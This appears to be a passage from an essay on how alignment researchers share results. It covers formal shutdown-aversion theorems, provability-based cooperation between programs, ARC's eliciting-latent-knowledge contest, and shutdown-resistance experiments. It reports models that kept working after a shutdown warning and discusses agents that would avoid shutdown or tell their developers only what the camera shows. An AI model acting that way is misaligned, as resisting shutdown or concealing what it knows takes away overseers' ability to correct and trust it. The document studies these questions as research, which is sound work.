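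Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total number of coins would be closer to what people mean by "useful". They rejected that measure because an agent that did well on it would always choose the long run, which is the preference they want to train away. Thornley argues that agents can still be useful under Neutrality+, which doesn't call for random choices when every option leaves the same lengths possible. But if a flat battery counts as shutdown, a delivery robot that follows the rule has no reason to spend time recharging.

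Thorstad also questions what the First Theorem shows, though not its proof. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something revolting than leave it on the ground, but drops it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to obey if asked to stop. It might also treat the request as evidence that something has gone badly wrong. Such an agent could care whether it had manipulated the button after a request, which would violate one of the theorem's six conditions.

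Thornley had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that nobody could be confident that training had made an aversion to manipulating the button strong and general enough. The two philosophers therefore disagree about a single named condition. When a dispute this narrow is about an experiment, running the shared code usually settles it, but rechecking the proof can't settle this disagreement.

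### Programs that prove they will cooperate

Yudkowsky and Christiano had collaborated on at least one paper, although Soares thought their programmes had not helped each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets, say, 3 and the other gets 0. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so in the ordinary game both defect.

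In this version the players are programs that can read each other's source code. A program could protect itself from exploitation by cooperating only with exact copies of itself, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy would end the cooperation. Simulating the opponent doesn't work either if the opponent does the same, because each simulation would contain another without end.

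FairBot, the paper's main example, searches for a proof instead. It cooperates if Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. To see what two FairBots do, let $A$ mean "the first cooperates", let $B$ mean "the second cooperates", and let $\Box$ mean "there is a proof that". By their definitions,

$$\Box A \to B, \qquad \Box B \to A$$

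A proof of "$A$ and $B$" would contain a proof of each part, and each program would then cooperate. Peano arithmetic can follow this reasoning, so it proves

$$\Box(A \land B) \to (A \land B)$$

The last step uses Löb's theorem. If a system of this kind can prove "if there is a proof of $\varphi$, then $\varphi$", it can also prove $\varphi$. Here $\varphi$ is "$A$ and $B$", so Peano arithmetic proves that both programs cooperate. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. They don't both defect, because FairBot defects only if no proof of cooperation exists.

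FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, even though it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. It looks for this second proof in a slightly stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The table shows what the program in each row does against the one in each column.

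| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| DefectBot | defects | defects | defects | defects |
| FairBot | cooperates | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| PrudentBot | defects | defects | cooperates | cooperates |

Barasz and colleagues call such programs modal agents because formulas in modal logic (here, the logic of provability) describe their behavior. An algorithm can work out how any two of them will act against each other, and two of the group released a program that does this and also checked the paper's results. This comes close to a shared library, since someone who invents a new modal agent can compute how it behaves against the old ones.

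Others have extended the work. The 2016 paper proves a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources, because the original FairBot may search through infinitely many proofs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) examines whether cooperative programs of different designs can work together. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), which is about agents that learn, rederives the FairBot result. That result came from an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev, whose proof Barasz and colleagues included with his permission.

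### A contest with counterexamples

A precise problem can be worth sharing before anyone has a theorem about it. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, held a contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The goal, as described in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, is to get a model to answer straightforward questions honestly when the answer is unambiguous and the model knows it. For example, a model guarding a diamond might know that a thief has replaced the diamond and put a photograph in front of the camera. Its developers want it to report the theft, but training it on answers that look right to people could teach it to describe what the camera shows.

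For each proposed way to train the model, ARC tried to describe a case in which a model trained that way would give plainly wrong answers despite having the information to answer correctly. One such case was enough to reject a proposal, even if it might never arise in practice. At the time of the contest, ARC had a counterexample to every method it had thought of.

Counterexamples are easy to reuse. In a post restating ideas from four other researchers, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gave one or two counterexamples to each idea. When another person sent in two rough proposals, ARC thought existing counterexamples probably covered them, and that person published both proposals to ask why. A newcomer could learn where an idea failed without repeating the work that exposed the flaw. Conceptual work often lacks an agreed way to judge results, and the counterexamples partly provided one.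 But ARC also judged the proposals itself, and deciding whether an imagined model is possible still takes judgement.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the center evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round and gave eight of them a total of $70,000. Over the whole contest, the center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. No proposal earned the maximum prize of $50,000.

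In a comment on the Alignment Forum's copy of *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, one winner suggested giving a quarter of the prize to Scott Viteri. The winner estimated that without an earlier comment by Viteri, they would have been only half as likely to have the winning idea. They calculated his share using the Shapley value, a rule for sharing credit that averages what each person adds over every order in which they could join. Viteri's comment would have added 0 if it came first, since it would have won nothing alone, and 0.5 if it joined the winner's work, since it raised the chance of success from 0.5 to 1, which gives an average of 0.25.

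The contest totals count entries and prizes, so they don't show how much later researchers relied on the winning ideas. To measure that, someone would have to trace each counterexample through later proposals and see whether researchers had avoided it, answered it or run into it again.

### One word with two meanings

Shared definitions matter most when people appear to be discussing the same thing. In Thornley's theorems, an agent is shutdown-averse if it "would deterministically choose Prevent in a shutdown-influencing state". Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues used a looser test of shutdown resistance. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for another would trigger a shutdown script. Models counted as resisting "if they nevertheless managed to answer subsequent questions".

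By this test, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team also explained that the way to shut down was to keep requesting problems, the three models they tested stopped resisting.

Cullen and colleagues cite experiments of this kind as early support for the theory that agents will resist shutdown. Thorstad replies that the models had been told to finish a task and may not have understood that shutdown should take priority. Someone who uses the experimenters' meaning can say that o3 resisted shutdown, while someone who uses Thornley's can say that nobody has shown it to be shutdown-averse. Both can accept all the data, so repeating the experiment would not settle the argument. They need a test that distinguishes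 refusing an order from misunderstanding it.

*ShutdownMod* (2026), which lists Thornley among its contacts, offers part of one. It inserts a shutdown request into recordings of AI agents at work. The agent can check a digital signature to see whether an authorised person sent the request, so doubt about its source is no longer an excuse for ignoring it. The paper also examines the reasons agents give for continuing and how easily they recognise that they are being tested. Because the method works on many kinds of recorded task, people on both sides could agree beforehand which results would count as resistance.

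### Argument maps and machine-checked proofs

When no experiment is available, researchers can at least share the structure of an argument. An argument map lists its claims and shows which ones are meant to support which. Thorstad does something similar in numbered steps for the argument from experiments:

1. Some current systems resist shutdown in some situations.
2. Without substantial intervention, some future systems probably will too.
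3. Without substantial intervention, some will probably resist even when their actions would cause an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad expects critics to accept the first two steps and question the third, because Schlatter's task involved no serious harm. A defender can now answer that objection without arguing about the rest. This is close to what IanWS asked of agent foundations. The map doesn't show how strongly one step supports the next, so readers may agree on every step and still draw different conclusions.

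A proof assistant is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if each line follows from the stated axioms and earlier results. Barasz and colleagues' more specialised program works out what modal agents do. Thornley's First Theorem would suit a proof assistant well because its conditions are explicit and its proof is too long for most readers to check closely. Once someone had formalised it, others could delete or weaken one condition and see which line of the proof failed.

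But a proof assistant can't check whether a definition captures the concern that motivated it. It could confirm that an agent following Neutrality+ will not give anything up to prevent shutdown, but not that people would find the agent useful, or that it would be safe if it created another agent without a shutdown button.

Thorstad also discusses a result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that shows the same problem with an assumption. It concerns an agent in a situation that never came up in training. For any set of rewards that makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to makes shutdown a worse choice, provided the agent cares enough about the future. If training makes every set of rewards that fits its examples equally likely, and there are many states the agent can keep returning to, the agent will probably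 avoid shutdown.

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but rejects the assumption, because trained models carry over what they have learned to similar cases. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. A proof assistant would verify the theorem whether or not its assumption holds. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to train models and test what they do in unfamiliar situations.
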